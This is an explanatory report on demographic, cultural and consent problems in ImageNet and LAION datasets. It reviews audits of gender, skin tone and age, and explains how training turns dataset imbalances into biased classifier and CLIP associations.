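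ImageNet had 3 million images by December 2008, when few of the platform's workers were Indian, and added about 8 million more over the next 16 months as the Indian share grew. However, the surveys count workers rather than tasks, and a few workers completed thousands of tasks while most did far fewer. Ross and colleagues also found that workers who mostly answered surveys were more likely to be American, which suggests the surveys understate the Indian share.

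Even a large minority has limited influence under majority voting. If only workers in India recognised a certain style of wedding dress, and a picture needed three yes votes out of five, the picture would pass about 0.1% of the time when 5% of workers were in India and about 25% of the time when 36% were. This example simplifies the real rule, and many people outside India recognise an Indian wedding, but it shows why recruiting workers from 167 countries does not guarantee that weddings from all those countries are included.

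The seven new annotators were a much narrower group, all with European backgrounds, from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that some categories were outside the annotators' experience, such as "abaya", a loose robe that many Muslim women wear, and that they had to learn about these online. The annotators recorded their definitions in a shared table, which kept them consistent but would also spread any misunderstanding to every picture in a category.

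Neither the original checks nor the relabelling measured how many wrong labels have a cultural cause. Such errors would barely change the overall error rate. The validation set has only 50 pictures labelled "abaya", so mislabelling all of them would add 0.1 percentage points.

Volkov and colleagues say their work does not address ImageNet's problematic categories or the origins of its images. It also covers only pictures that the original workers accepted. If those workers rejected a photograph of a bridegroom because his clothes looked wrong to them, it is not in the validation set, so relabelling the set cannot detect that error.

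## Gender, skin tone and age of the people in the images

Yang and colleagues studied the gender, skin colour and age of the people in ImageNet's person categories. They drew 100 random pictures from each of the 139 categories that had passed their tests for offensiveness and imageability and held at least 100 pictures. Mechanical Turk workers then made 109,545 judgements about these attributes across the 13,900 pictures. American anti-discrimination law also protects attributes such as religion, national origin and disability, but the team considered gender, skin colour and age the only protected attributes a photograph could show.

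Each worker saw a picture with its category name and definition, clicked on everyone who looked like a member of the category, and ticked boxes to describe them. The choices were male, female or unsure for gender; light, medium or dark for skin tone; and four age bands. The labels apply to the whole picture, so a picture of a man and a woman counts as both male and female. For each label, the team required agreement from at least two workers and at least half of those asked. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the pictures.

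To find careless workers, the team used test pictures with known answers. It divided the number of boxes that matched the known answers by the number that appeared in either the worker's answers or the known ones, and dropped anyone whose average was below 0.5. A worker could get skin colour wrong on every picture of one person and still stay in the study, because getting gender and age right gives two matching boxes out of four, a score of 0.5. The requirement that workers agree would catch some of these errors.

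Yang and colleagues counted fewer women than men overall, although some categories were mostly female. They show this in a chart and give no overall percentage. They report that an average of 6.2% of a category's pictures had the skin colour label "dark". The share was far higher for "rapper" (66.4%), "first lady" (51.9%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). Most of the pictures of first ladies show Michelle Obama, who was first lady while the team was building ImageNet.

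Without these three categories, whose percentages add up to about 153, the average falls from 6.2% to about 5.2% across the other 136. A typical category therefore had about five pictures of dark-skinned people in its sample of 100, too few to tell whether a classifier does worse on them.

### People who appear by accident

Most of the people in ImageNet-1K appear in pictures of something else, such as a fish they are holding or a dog beside them. In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) used one network to detect faces in the 1.28 million training pictures and another, called DEX, to estimate the age and gender of each face. They did the same for the 1.18 million pictures in the person categories of ImageNet-21K.

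| Estimated age | ImageNet-1K: share of faces | Women and girls in this age group | Person categories: share of faces | Women and girls in this age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 7.1% | 43% | 5.0% | 33% |
| 15–29 | 50.8% | 47% | 41.6% | 41% |
| 30–44 | 26.8% | 34% | 28.4% | 26% |
| 45–59 | 13.6% | 37% | 20.6% | 18% |
| 60 and over | 1.7% | 47% | 4.5% | 32% |
| All ages | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 31.1% |

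Men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group in ImageNet-1K, with 27.1% of the faces. In the person categories, women made up fewer than one in five of the faces aged 45 to 59. DEX, the model used to estimate ages, is least accurate for children and older people. In a test, its estimates for people over 60 were off by 8.4 years on average, so it may have put some of them in the next younger age group.

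Dulhanty and Wong also ranked the ImageNet-1K categories by gender, leaving out those with few faces. The most male categories included three fish (barracouta, gar and tench), "rugby ball" and "assault rifle". The most female categories were mainly clothes and dogs, including "brassiere" (88.6%), "golden retriever" (88.3%) and "Maltese dog" (82.1%). Men posing with their catch would explain the fish. The dogs are harder to explain, but some of the faces counted as female may be the dogs' own, because the program assigned a gender to anything the first network detected as a face.

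Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, repeated the count with a different program, InsightFace, and included the validation pictures. InsightFace classified 73,746 people as men and 26,840 as women, so women made up 26.7% of those it classified. That is 15 percentage points below Dulhanty and Wong's figure for almost the same pictures.

InsightFace found about 34,500 fewer faces in the training set than the 132,201 in the earlier audit, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap between their gender figures. If the two programs had assigned the same gender to every face they both found, about 83% of the extra faces in the earlier audit would have to be female. More probably, the programs assigned different genders to many of the same faces. Across the 1,000 categories, their counts of people were closely correlated (0.97), but their measures of gender were less so (0.72)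 and their average ages less still (0.57). Both programs estimated a lower average age for women than for men. InsightFace's estimates were 26 for women and 33 for men.

Both programs probably missed many people. InsightFace found a face in about 6.3% of the pictures, far below Luccioni and Crawford's 17%.

Prabhu and Birhane then looked at which objects appear with which gender. Among the 17 categories of musical instrument, women were most common with the harp, cello, oboe, flute and violin, and men with the drum, banjo, trombone, trumpet and saxophone. People photographed with working and herding dogs were more often men. These patterns match stereotypes that earlier researchers described for musicians and dog owners. But Prabhu and Birhane took the gender estimates for this part from Dulhanty and Wong's audit, so their result for dogs does not independently confirm the earlier one.

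### Sexualised pictures and consent

Prabhu and Birhane also searched ImageNet-1K for sexual pictures taken or used without consent. They used a program to score every picture for sexual content, then averaged the scores within each category. Five categories stood out, all showing mainly young women: "bikini", two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, "miniskirt" and "brassiere". Five volunteers then checked about 7,000 pictures by hand and unanimously placed 61 of them in one of four groups: voyeuristic beach photographs, pictures taken up a woman's skirt, exposed genitals and pornography. The "bikini" category had 24 of the beach photographs.

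These 61 pictures are less than 1% of those checked, but the dataset probably contains more. The volunteers saw only about one in every 190 of its pictures, and a single dissenting vote excluded a picture. Some cases also depend on context. One picture in the "kimono" category was by the art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, and Prabhu and Birhane note that possessing it would be a crime in some countries.

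The harm to each woman in these pictures does not depend on how many others there are. Prabhu and Birhane could easily use commercial face-search websites to find the real names of some of the women, including teachers, doctors and professors. The researchers alerted the dataset's curators and did not publish details, to avoid drawing attention to the women.

Their objection about consent also applies to ordinary pictures. They found infants or children in 30 categories, including "bassinet", "crib" and "bib". Some dataset builders rely on Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a photograph, but these licences cover only copyright, not the consent of the person in the picture.

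### Measuring skin colour from a photograph

Yang and colleagues based their three skin groups on the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure from dermatology:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

L* is the lightness of the skin, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) lists the six usual groups as very light, light, intermediate, tan, brown and dark. Yang and colleagues merged these into three groups.

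ITA measures skin tone well when the instrument supplies its own light. In a photograph, L* and b* also depend on the lighting, as these invented values for one person's cheek illustrate.

| Lighting | L* | b* | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even daylight | 65 | 18 | 39.8° |
| Shade | 55 | 18 | 15.5° |
| Warm indoor lamp | 65 | 30 | 26.6° |

*TrustSkin* (2025) puts the border between the three lighter groups and the three darker ones at 28°. The same cheek can measure above 28° in daylight and below it in shade or lamplight. The result can also depend on which part of the face a program measures and how. *True to Tone?* (2026) extracted skin colour from the same portraits in four ways, which could put one person in different groups, so it chose the group by majority vote.

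In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) compared the lightness of 345 volunteers' faces in photographs from various cameras with readings from a handheld meter that measures skin colour under its own lamps. Lightness varied widely between photographs of the same person. Only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings, which ImageNet's pictures lack, reduced the variation.

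Yang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not computing ITA from pixels. Their workers compared each person with example pictures and had instructions to ignore the lighting. People are fairly good at this, but they bring their own assumptions. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to rate people on the ten-tone Monk scale. Photographers in the same country were consistent with one another, but the two countries differed significantly on three pictures, with the Indian photographers tending to choose lighter tones.

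Each photographer rated 19 people in good light and again in difficult light, so about two such differences would be expected by chance. But Schumann and colleagues also found systematic regional differences in a larger study with workers from five regions. They recommend using more raters per picture and drawing them from several regions. Yang and colleagues often stopped at two raters per picture, and do not report where their workers lived.

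### Auditing data with models trained on similar data

A program that estimates gender or age is trained on an earlier collection of faces. If that collection had few dark-skinned women, the program will probably misjudge dark-skinned women in the dataset being audited, and the audit will undercount them.

Dulhanty and Wong tested how accurately DEX identifies gender on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from three African and three European countries. DEX identified every man correctly, whatever his skin tone. It was right for 98% of the women with the lightest skin and 63% of those with the darkest. Across the darker half of the six-point skin scale, it averaged 69% for women. At that rate, in a group of 500 dark-skinned women and 500 dark-skinned men, DEX would label about 345 people as women.

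These tests can be used to correct the 41.6% figure. Let p be the true share of women, r the reported share, and w and m the program's accuracy for women and men. The program counts w of the women and 1 − m of the men as female, so

r = p × w + (1 − p) × (1 − m), which gives p = (r + m − 1) / (w + m − 1)

| Accuracy figures from | Women | Men | Corrected share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA-REAL, a set of faces used to test age estimates | 88.0% | 94.2% | 43.5% |
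| Pilot Parliaments, three lightest skin types | about 97% | 100% | about 43% |
| Pilot Parliaments, all skin types | 83.6% | 100% | 49.8% |

If the skin tones in ImageNet-1K were as varied as those in the parliamentary portraits, men and women would be almost equally common. The skin tones are probably much less varied, which favours a figure near 43%, but the audit did not measure the skin tones of the women in ImageNet, which are needed to choose between the rows. Corrections of this kind are also uncertain because people assigned the skin types in the parliamentary set by looking at photographs, a method Howard and colleagues found unreliable.

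Face detectors can introduce the same error earlier, because an audit omits any face the detector misses. For this reason, Yang and colleagues decided against using a detector to mark people in the pictures. Dulhanty and Wong found that their detector worked almost equally well for every age and gender group, but they did not check it by skin tone.

### Perceived gender, and labels kept private

Every count so far records how someone looks to a stranger or a program. Clothes, hair and build may not reveal gender identity, a person's own sense of their gender, so the counts can't show how many transgender or non-binary people are in ImageNet. DEX scores each face from 0 to 1, and Dulhanty and Wong divided the faces into male and female at 0.5, while acknowledging that two categories are inadequate. Yang and colleagues let workers answer "unsure", but workers seldom chose it except for "birth"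 (58.2% of pictures), which shows newborn babies, and "scuba diver" (16.5%), where masks and suits hide most of the person.

Labels for perceived gender are still useful for checking whether a classifier fails more often on people who look like women, because the classifier also has only appearances to go on. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, released such labels for part of Open Images for this purpose. They used human annotators because automatic ones might be biased, and they oppose using the labels to build programs that classify people by gender. Prabhu and Birhane call classifying gender by appearance scientifically flawed, and admit that doing so in their own audit was a moral paradox.

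Yang and colleagues chose not to release their labels for individual pictures because they expected some to be wrong despite their checks, and a wrong label for gender, skin colour or age could distress the person in the photograph. Instead, they offered to supply sets of pictures balanced for one attribute at a time. They acknowledge that outsiders therefore cannot use the labels to measure a classifier's errors for each group. As a compromise, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, provide labels for gender and race only on request. They also found that two people judging race from pictures agreed only moderately.

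### LAION-5B and collections of faces

The same difficulties have arisen in recent audits of the much larger collections that newer models learn from. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures. They could download fewer than half of the pictures, in which they found 79,902 usable faces. They ran two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, on every face.

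| Pictures | Audit | Program | Share of women and girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, training | Dulhanty and Wong | DEX | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, training and validation | Prabhu and Birhane | InsightFace | 26.7% |
| ImageNet-21K, person categories | Dulhanty and Wong | DEX | 31.1% |
| LAION-5B sample | Dominguez-Catena and colleagues | FairFace | 39% to 43% |
| LAION-5B sample | Dominguez-Catena and colleagues | DeepFace | below 30% |

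These figures can't show whether LAION-5B has a larger share of women than ImageNet-1K, because changing the program affects the result at least as much as changing the dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but this covers only random sampling error, and the results from their two programs differ by ten points or more. The two sets of results also conflict on whether Black women are rarer than expected from the shares of women and of Black people.

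Comparisons that use a single program are safer. Dulhanty and Wong used DEX on both parts of ImageNet and found a smaller share of women in the person categories than in ImageNet-1K. Adjusting for the accuracy figures from APPA-REAL would not remove this gap. Some patterns recur whichever program researchers use. Men are the majority in every row of the table, and women tend to be younger than men in both ImageNet-1K and LAION-5B. The programs may share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but Yang and colleagues' human workers also found more men than women in the person categories.

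The results for skin colour and race are harder to compare. FairFace and DeepFace estimate that 50% to 60% of the people in LAION-5B are white. "White" is a racial category, whereas Yang and colleagues' "light" refers to skin colour and can include people from Korea or Lebanon.

Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, audited the skin tones in several face datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2, which contain pictures of celebrities and other public figures. They trained a network to place faces on the ten-tone Monk scale. Lighter tones dominated, and none of the datasets, even those designed for testing fairness, had many faces in the darkest five tones. The 6.2% figure for ImageNet's person categories also shows a shortage of darker skin, but the sizes of the two shortages can't be compared, because Matias and colleagues used ten groups instead of three and a network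 instead of people to classify skin tone.

Their audit is also partly circular, because the network learned from part of a collection of 42,313 pictures, some of which came from CelebA and FairFace, two of the datasets the team then audited. On FACET, another audited dataset, the network chose the same tone as the human annotators only 27% of the time and came within one tone 70% of the time. Human annotators also often disagree with each other. In a study by Matias and colleagues, annotators labelling the same people chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time, though 88% of their answers were within one tone of each other. An audit like this can probably detect a severe shortage of dark-skinned people but not a difference of a few percentage points.

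### What share to expect

Whether a group is underrepresented depends on what its share should be. For women, the choice of standard makes little difference across a whole dataset, because an equal split and their share of the world's population are both about half. For skin colour, race and age, the possible standards give different shares.

Several of the audits use equal shares as their standard for balance. Matias and colleagues treat 10% for each skin tone as ideal, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare each of six racial groups with a baseline of 16%. This standard depends on how the auditor draws the groups. FairFace normally separates East Asians from Southeast Asians, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues merged them to match DeepFace. If the two groups were kept separate, the baseline for each of the seven groups would be 14%, and the combined baseline for the two Asian groups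 would be almost 29% instead of 16%.

Comparing the images with the world population avoids that problem, but for skin tone the comparison can only be rough because there is no worldwide census of it. Sub-Saharan Africa alone has about one in seven of the world's people, most of them dark-skinned, so the 6.2% figure for dark skin is well below any plausible world figure. People over 60 make up more than a tenth of the world's population but only 1.7% of the faces in ImageNet-1K.

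For a category such as "nurse" or "programmer", it may be more reasonable to compare the pictures with the people who do the job. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that image searches exaggerate real gender ratios in occupations, so a category filled by web search may not match the workforce either. The right standard also depends on the use. Yang and colleagues suggest equal numbers of men and women for a program that should recognise activities equally well for both, and census figures for one that should reflect the world as it is. No standard fits every category, since pictures of a "baby" cannot show a balanced range of ages.

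Whether a skin tone looks over- or under-represented in a category can depend on the population used for comparison. In "basketball player", 34.5% of pictures are labelled "dark", more than five times the average for the person categories, and Yang and colleagues say this fits a stereotype. However, most players in the main American professional league are Black, so the figure is low compared with that league. The share among everyone in the world who plays basketball is unknown.

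## How training turns common pictures into a classifier's expectations

The make-up of a dataset affects a classifier's answers through the loss. Take all the training pictures that show some visible feature, and suppose that a share q of them carry the label "bridegroom" and the rest carry "chain mail". A network that cannot tell these pictures apart has to give them all the same probability p of "bridegroom". Its average loss on them is

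−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. Training therefore pushes the network's probability towards the share of such pictures that had the label.

Bayes' rule gives that share from the frequency of the feature in each category. Suppose the two categories are the same size, and ornamented metallic dress appears in 2% of the "bridegroom" pictures and 30% of the "chain mail" pictures. (These figures are invented.) Then

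P(bridegroom | dress) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.0625

If each category had 1,000 pictures, 20 pictures of bridegrooms and 300 of chain mail would have the feature, so bridegrooms would make up 20 of those 320 pictures, or 6.25%.

| "Bridegroom" pictures with such dress | "Chain mail" pictures with such dress | Probability of "bridegroom" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% |

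All the labels in this example are correct. "Chain mail" is the right answer for 300 of the 320 training pictures, so a classifier that gives this answer for every such picture will be right about 94% of the time on a benchmark with the same mix. The answer is often wrong when the mix is different, as in a wedding photographer's albums from a city where most men in such dress are getting married.

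A real picture contains more than one clue. Suppose a man's face is visible in 90% of the "bridegroom" pictures and 30% of the "chain mail" pictures, and faces and dress occur independently within each category. A picture with both the face and the dress then has a "bridegroom" probability of 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.09), or about 17%. The face raises that probability, but "chain mail" remains more likely. Something like this may explain why the ImageNet network tested by Shankar and colleagues often labelled Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", although their saliency maps pointed to the face rather than the dress.

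### Evidence from the background

Bayes' rule takes the features as given, but a network has to learn them from pixels. The loss does not require these features to belong to the labelled object. If bridegrooms usually stand in front of churches in the training images, a church is useful evidence for "bridegroom".

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how much networks depend on such evidence. They cut the labelled objects out of ImageNet validation pictures and filled the holes with an image-editing program, which left 1,137 scenes without their objects. Six representative networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one. The team also placed the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds,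 which lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. The networks relied mainly on the object, but its usual surroundings helped.

The team also pasted objects into scenes from other categories and ranked the pairs by how similar the two categories were, according to the weights of ten ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar, and it declined in all 35 models tested, even after the team accounted for the object's size and position. Some scenes had the opposite effect, particularly those of human surroundings. An ordinary-looking object in a setting that is rare in ImageNet would probably lose some of the help that a familiar scene gives, though Bersch and colleagues did not compare countries or households.

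The way many networks combine evidence makes the background matter more. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, examines networks that divide a picture into a grid and average the features of all N cells before the last layer. Because that layer is linear, the score for the whole picture equals the average of the scores each cell would get separately:

z = (1/N) × sum of z_i

A cell that shows a wall counts as much as one that shows the object, so averaging can hide strong evidence from a small object. Karjauv tested five classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of natural pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The classifiers named the right category for only 4% to 23% of the pictures, but that category was the top answer in at least one cell for 31% to 57%. Requiring only one matching cell is a generous test, since each picture has many cells. Still, the result suggests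 that some errors occurred because the rest of the picture outweighed the object.

### Broad groups come first

Networks also learn some distinctions much sooner than others. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained networks on ImageNet-1K. After each pass through the training pictures, they checked whether the networks' answers fell into the right broad group. They formed three groups from WordNet's upper levels: 522 categories of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 of other things. A network that mistook a husky for a malamute would still get the group right. For comparison, they randomly sorted the same 1,000 categories into three groups of the same sizes.

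ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after six passes but needed 64 for the random groups. The team also compared distances between categories in WordNet with distances between their pictures inside the network. The correlation rose quickly, peaked at about 0.6 midway through training and then declined as the network separated the individual categories.

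Training never used the WordNet hierarchy, and the loss penalizes "husky" and "coffee mug" equally as wrong answers for a malamute. Malashin and colleagues attribute the early grouping to shared features. Fur and muzzles appear in the pictures of many categories, so training adjusts the weights for them more often than those for a detail of one breed. WordNet's broad groups happen to match many of these visual similarities. A network trained on ImageNet-1K therefore does not necessarily learn every odd placement in WordNet, such as "policewoman" under "policeman", even though the dataset's categories come from WordNet.

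The list of categories still affects which shared features a network gets the most training on. ImageNet-1K has many more categories for dog breeds than for people, so by the same reasoning a network should get far more training on the features dogs share than on those people share, although people also appear in many pictures of other things. Malashin and colleagues did not test this.

### Basketball and skin colour

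A classifier can learn a bias even from a balanced category. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) reports an example in ImageNet's "basketball" category, where similar shares of the training pictures show at least one Black person and at least one white person.

To find which pictures best fitted the "basketball" category according to a trained network, researchers changed each picture's pixels in tiny steps calculated to make the network misclassify it. They called a picture a prototype if the network still classified it as "basketball" after ten steps, and a criticism if a single step changed the classification.

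| "Basketball" pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of similar photographs from the web that differed most obviously in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled all the pictures of Black people "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. Stock and Cisse don't say how many pairs they tried or how many prototypes they inspected, so the result shows that the association exists but not how often it causes errors.

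They suggest that Black people may be more common in "basketball" than in the other categories. Bayes' rule makes this explanation plausible. Suppose the only other category were "volleyball", with the same number of pictures, and that 5% of the volleyball pictures showed a Black person and 90% a white person (both figures are invented). Seeing a Black person would then make "basketball" 91% likely (0.53 / (0.53 + 0.05)), while seeing a white person would make it 38% likely (0.55 / (0.55 + 0.90)). Balancing one category at a time would not remove this association, because it depends on the difference between categories.

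Clothing may also contribute. Stock and Cisse used a program to rank the parts of one test picture by importance, and the player's jersey ranked near the top. If more of the Black players in the training pictures were professionals in uniform, the network could have learned to rely on uniforms and arenas. The paired photographs make it less likely that this is the full explanation, but pairs from the web can differ in many small ways.

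Stock and Cisse also found that the network very often gave the label "ping-pong ball" to pictures of Asian people dressed in red. It often labelled street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light". The same kind of learning produced all these errors, though only some of them are demeaning.

### Association tests on networks trained without labels

The basketball network learned from labels, so training favoured any feature that helped separate "basketball" from the other 999 categories. Some newer methods train on the pictures alone. *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases* (2022) notes that researchers expected these methods to avoid biases that labels carry.

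Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two such models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. Both were trained on the ImageNet contest pictures. iGPT learns to predict the next pixel of a picture from the pixels before it. SimCLRv2 learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, which it makes by, for example, cropping and blurring.

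Their method adapts the implicit association test from psychology, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. People who sort faster when "flower" and "pleasant" share a key than when "insect" and "pleasant" do are said to associate flowers with pleasantness. A network has no reaction time, so Steed and Caliskan compared vectors instead:

1. Choose pictures for two groups, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and for two attributes, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant things).
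2. For each picture w in X or Y, compute s(w), its average cosine similarity to the pictures in A minus its average cosine similarity to those in B.
3. Compute the effect size, d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).
4. Regroup the pictures of X and Y in every possible way that keeps the groups the same size. The share of regroupings with a larger difference than the real one is the p-value.

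A positive d means that the model's associations run in the expected direction. Six of the 15 tests are below.

| Association tested | iGPT: d | SimCLRv2: d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
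| Lighter skin with pleasant things, darker skin with unpleasant | 1.26 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| European Americans with pleasant things, African Americans with unpleasant | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

In eight of the 15 tests, at least one model had a significant association in the same direction as people do. These include the harmless test about flowers and two versions of the weapons test. Steed and Caliskan counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, which is a lenient threshold. With 15 tests on two models, about three of the 30 results would pass by chance. Thirteen passed, so chance cannot easily explain the overall pattern, though it could explain some individual results.

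The null results are hard to interpret because several of the tests used fewer than ten pictures per group. The test of European and African Americans, for example, used six of each. In a separate test with 40 pictures each of white and Black people, iGPT's vectors did associate white people with pleasant things (d = 1.16).

A high similarity between two pictures can also have a simple visual cause. Pictures for "career" came from searches for words such as "business" and "office", and if they contain many dark suits, they will resemble pictures of men in dark suits. Steed and Caliskan chose pictures with plain backgrounds where they could, which reduces such effects but does not remove them. The association of men with suits is itself part of the stereotype, so the effect of clothing can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the stereotype.

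The study shows that a model can acquire such associations without being given category names. The list of categories may still have influenced the model, because the ImageNet team used it to decide which pictures to collect. A model trained without labels is still trained on the pictures gathered under "bikini", "miniskirt" and "brassiere", and a different choice of categories would have given it different pictures of women to learn from. Steed and Caliskan used a small sample of ten computer-generated portraits, cropped each below the neck and had iGPT fill in the rest eight times. Of the completions for women, 52.5% had a bikini or low-cut top. For men, 7.5% were shirtless or had a low-cut top, and 42.5% wore suits or other work clothes.

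### Whether further training removes the bias

An association inside a pretrained network matters less if later training erases it. Wang and Russakovsky point out that tests of a network's internal features do not measure its behaviour on a later task, and that studies of language models have found little correlation between the test results and that behaviour. Their experiments and those of Salman and colleagues measured behaviour after fine-tuning.

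Salman and colleagues found the same effect with a chain-like pattern as with the yellow disc. The pattern pushes ImageNet networks towards "chainlink fence", and it also skewed the answers of networks fine-tuned to recognise birds, flowers, food or scenes. Networks trained only on the fine-tuning datasets were unaffected.

They also tested biases closer to the social ones. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats on pictures that showed people with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on new pictures of dogs and cats without people. The network remained more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether they retrained every layer or only the last.

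Another experiment used faces from CelebA. The first training set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so a network could use gender to guess age. The fine-tuning set had 2,500 faces from each group. Even after the team retrained every layer on these balanced faces, the network relied more on gender than a network that had started from balanced data.

Frozen layers therefore cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. The face network was trained to tell old from young both before and after fine-tuning. It may already have made so few errors on the new pictures that fine-tuning changed its weights little. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained on gender and then fine-tuned for other attributes, such as earrings, so their networks had more to relearn.

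Salman and colleagues looked for any remaining sensitivity, while Wang and Russakovsky tested how far a developer could reduce it without losing much performance. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, and a pretrained network called MoCo had a gap of 46 percentage points between its false-positive rates for women and men. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share to 40%, the gap fell to 5 points. The network's AUC, a measure of performance on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. Giving more weight to the existing pictures of women reduced the gap from 45 points to 17.

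Both sets of results can be true if changing the fine-tuning data usually weakens an inherited bias but equal numbers do not always remove it. Wang and Russakovsky say that developers may sometimes need to overcorrect. They also found that an inherited bias is more likely to persist when the new data is biased in the same way and when the new task is harder to learn than the biased shortcut.

Having too few examples of one kind of object causes a similar problem. Wang and Russakovsky compared a network pretrained on part of ImageNet with one pretrained on GeoDE, a newer collection gathered for geographic variety. They fine-tuned both on only 128 pictures. Of these, 10% came from Dollar Street, which shows household objects from many countries, and the rest came from COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions. On Dollar Street test pictures, the ImageNet network had the right object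 among its top five answers 8.4% of the time, and the GeoDE network 13.1%. With 20% of the fine-tuning pictures from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%.

Thirteen more suitable pictures raised accuracy more than a better pretraining set did. But Wang and Russakovsky do not report how accurate the GeoDE network was with the same 20%, and it might have improved as much. All three accuracies are also too low for practical use.

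Pretraining doesn't always make a bias worse. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much networks depend on where things are in a picture, and found that fine-tuned networks depended on position slightly less than those trained from scratch.

### Models that learn from captions

CLIP and similar models have no fixed list of categories. A user can supply any labels and pick the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. Someone sorting wedding photographs could add the label "sherwani", which no ImageNet-1K classifier can output, for the long coat that many South Asian bridegrooms wear. The label will work well only if enough captions in the training data used the word.

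Learning from captions does not remove the other effects. In tests by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy also fell as backgrounds became less similar to the object. And words in captions can become associated with the people in the pictures, much as category names can.

Girrbach and colleagues examined this in LAION-400M, from which several versions of CLIP learned. A detection program found 276.8 million people in the pictures, 199.9 million of whom appeared large enough to label. Three language models that accept images were used to label the perceived gender and race of a sample of these people. Except for some pictures of mixed groups, the team kept a label only when all three models gave the same one. The team then trained two classifiers on these labels and used them to label everyone else.

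About 42% of the labelled boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest show people of both genders or give no clear sign of gender. Men therefore make up about 55% of those with a single gender label. The classifier marked about 28% as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It marked more than half as unclear, so white people make up more than half of those who received a racial label.

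Captions also differ between groups. The team searched them for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share among pictures with crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A 206% increase means the share roughly tripled. A picture whose caption contains a crime-related word could show a victim, a lawyer or an actor rather than someone accused of a crime. But a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions would learn the association in any of these cases.

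Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely models follow the data, using more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and computed the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men, using almost the same formula as Steed and Caliskan.

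The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures of women and men the team used. A straight line could account for between 57% and 71% of the variation between words, a share known as R² and found by squaring the correlation. The team also generated pictures for each word with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related LAION collection. The share of women in those pictures gave an R² of about 64%. More flexible curves improved the CLIP predictions by only one to three percentage points.

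R² measures how well the data predicts which words lean towards women or men in the model's pictures, and it is unaffected by how strongly they lean. It is not the share of the bias that the data caused, though these figures are easy to misread that way. Suppose women appeared in 80% of the training pictures captioned "nurse", 50% of those captioned "client" and 20% of those captioned "sailor", and in 95%, 50% and 5% of the pictures a model generated for the same words. A line would fit these points perfectly and R² would be 100%, although the model had widened the gap between "nurse" and "sailor" from 60 to 90 percentage points.

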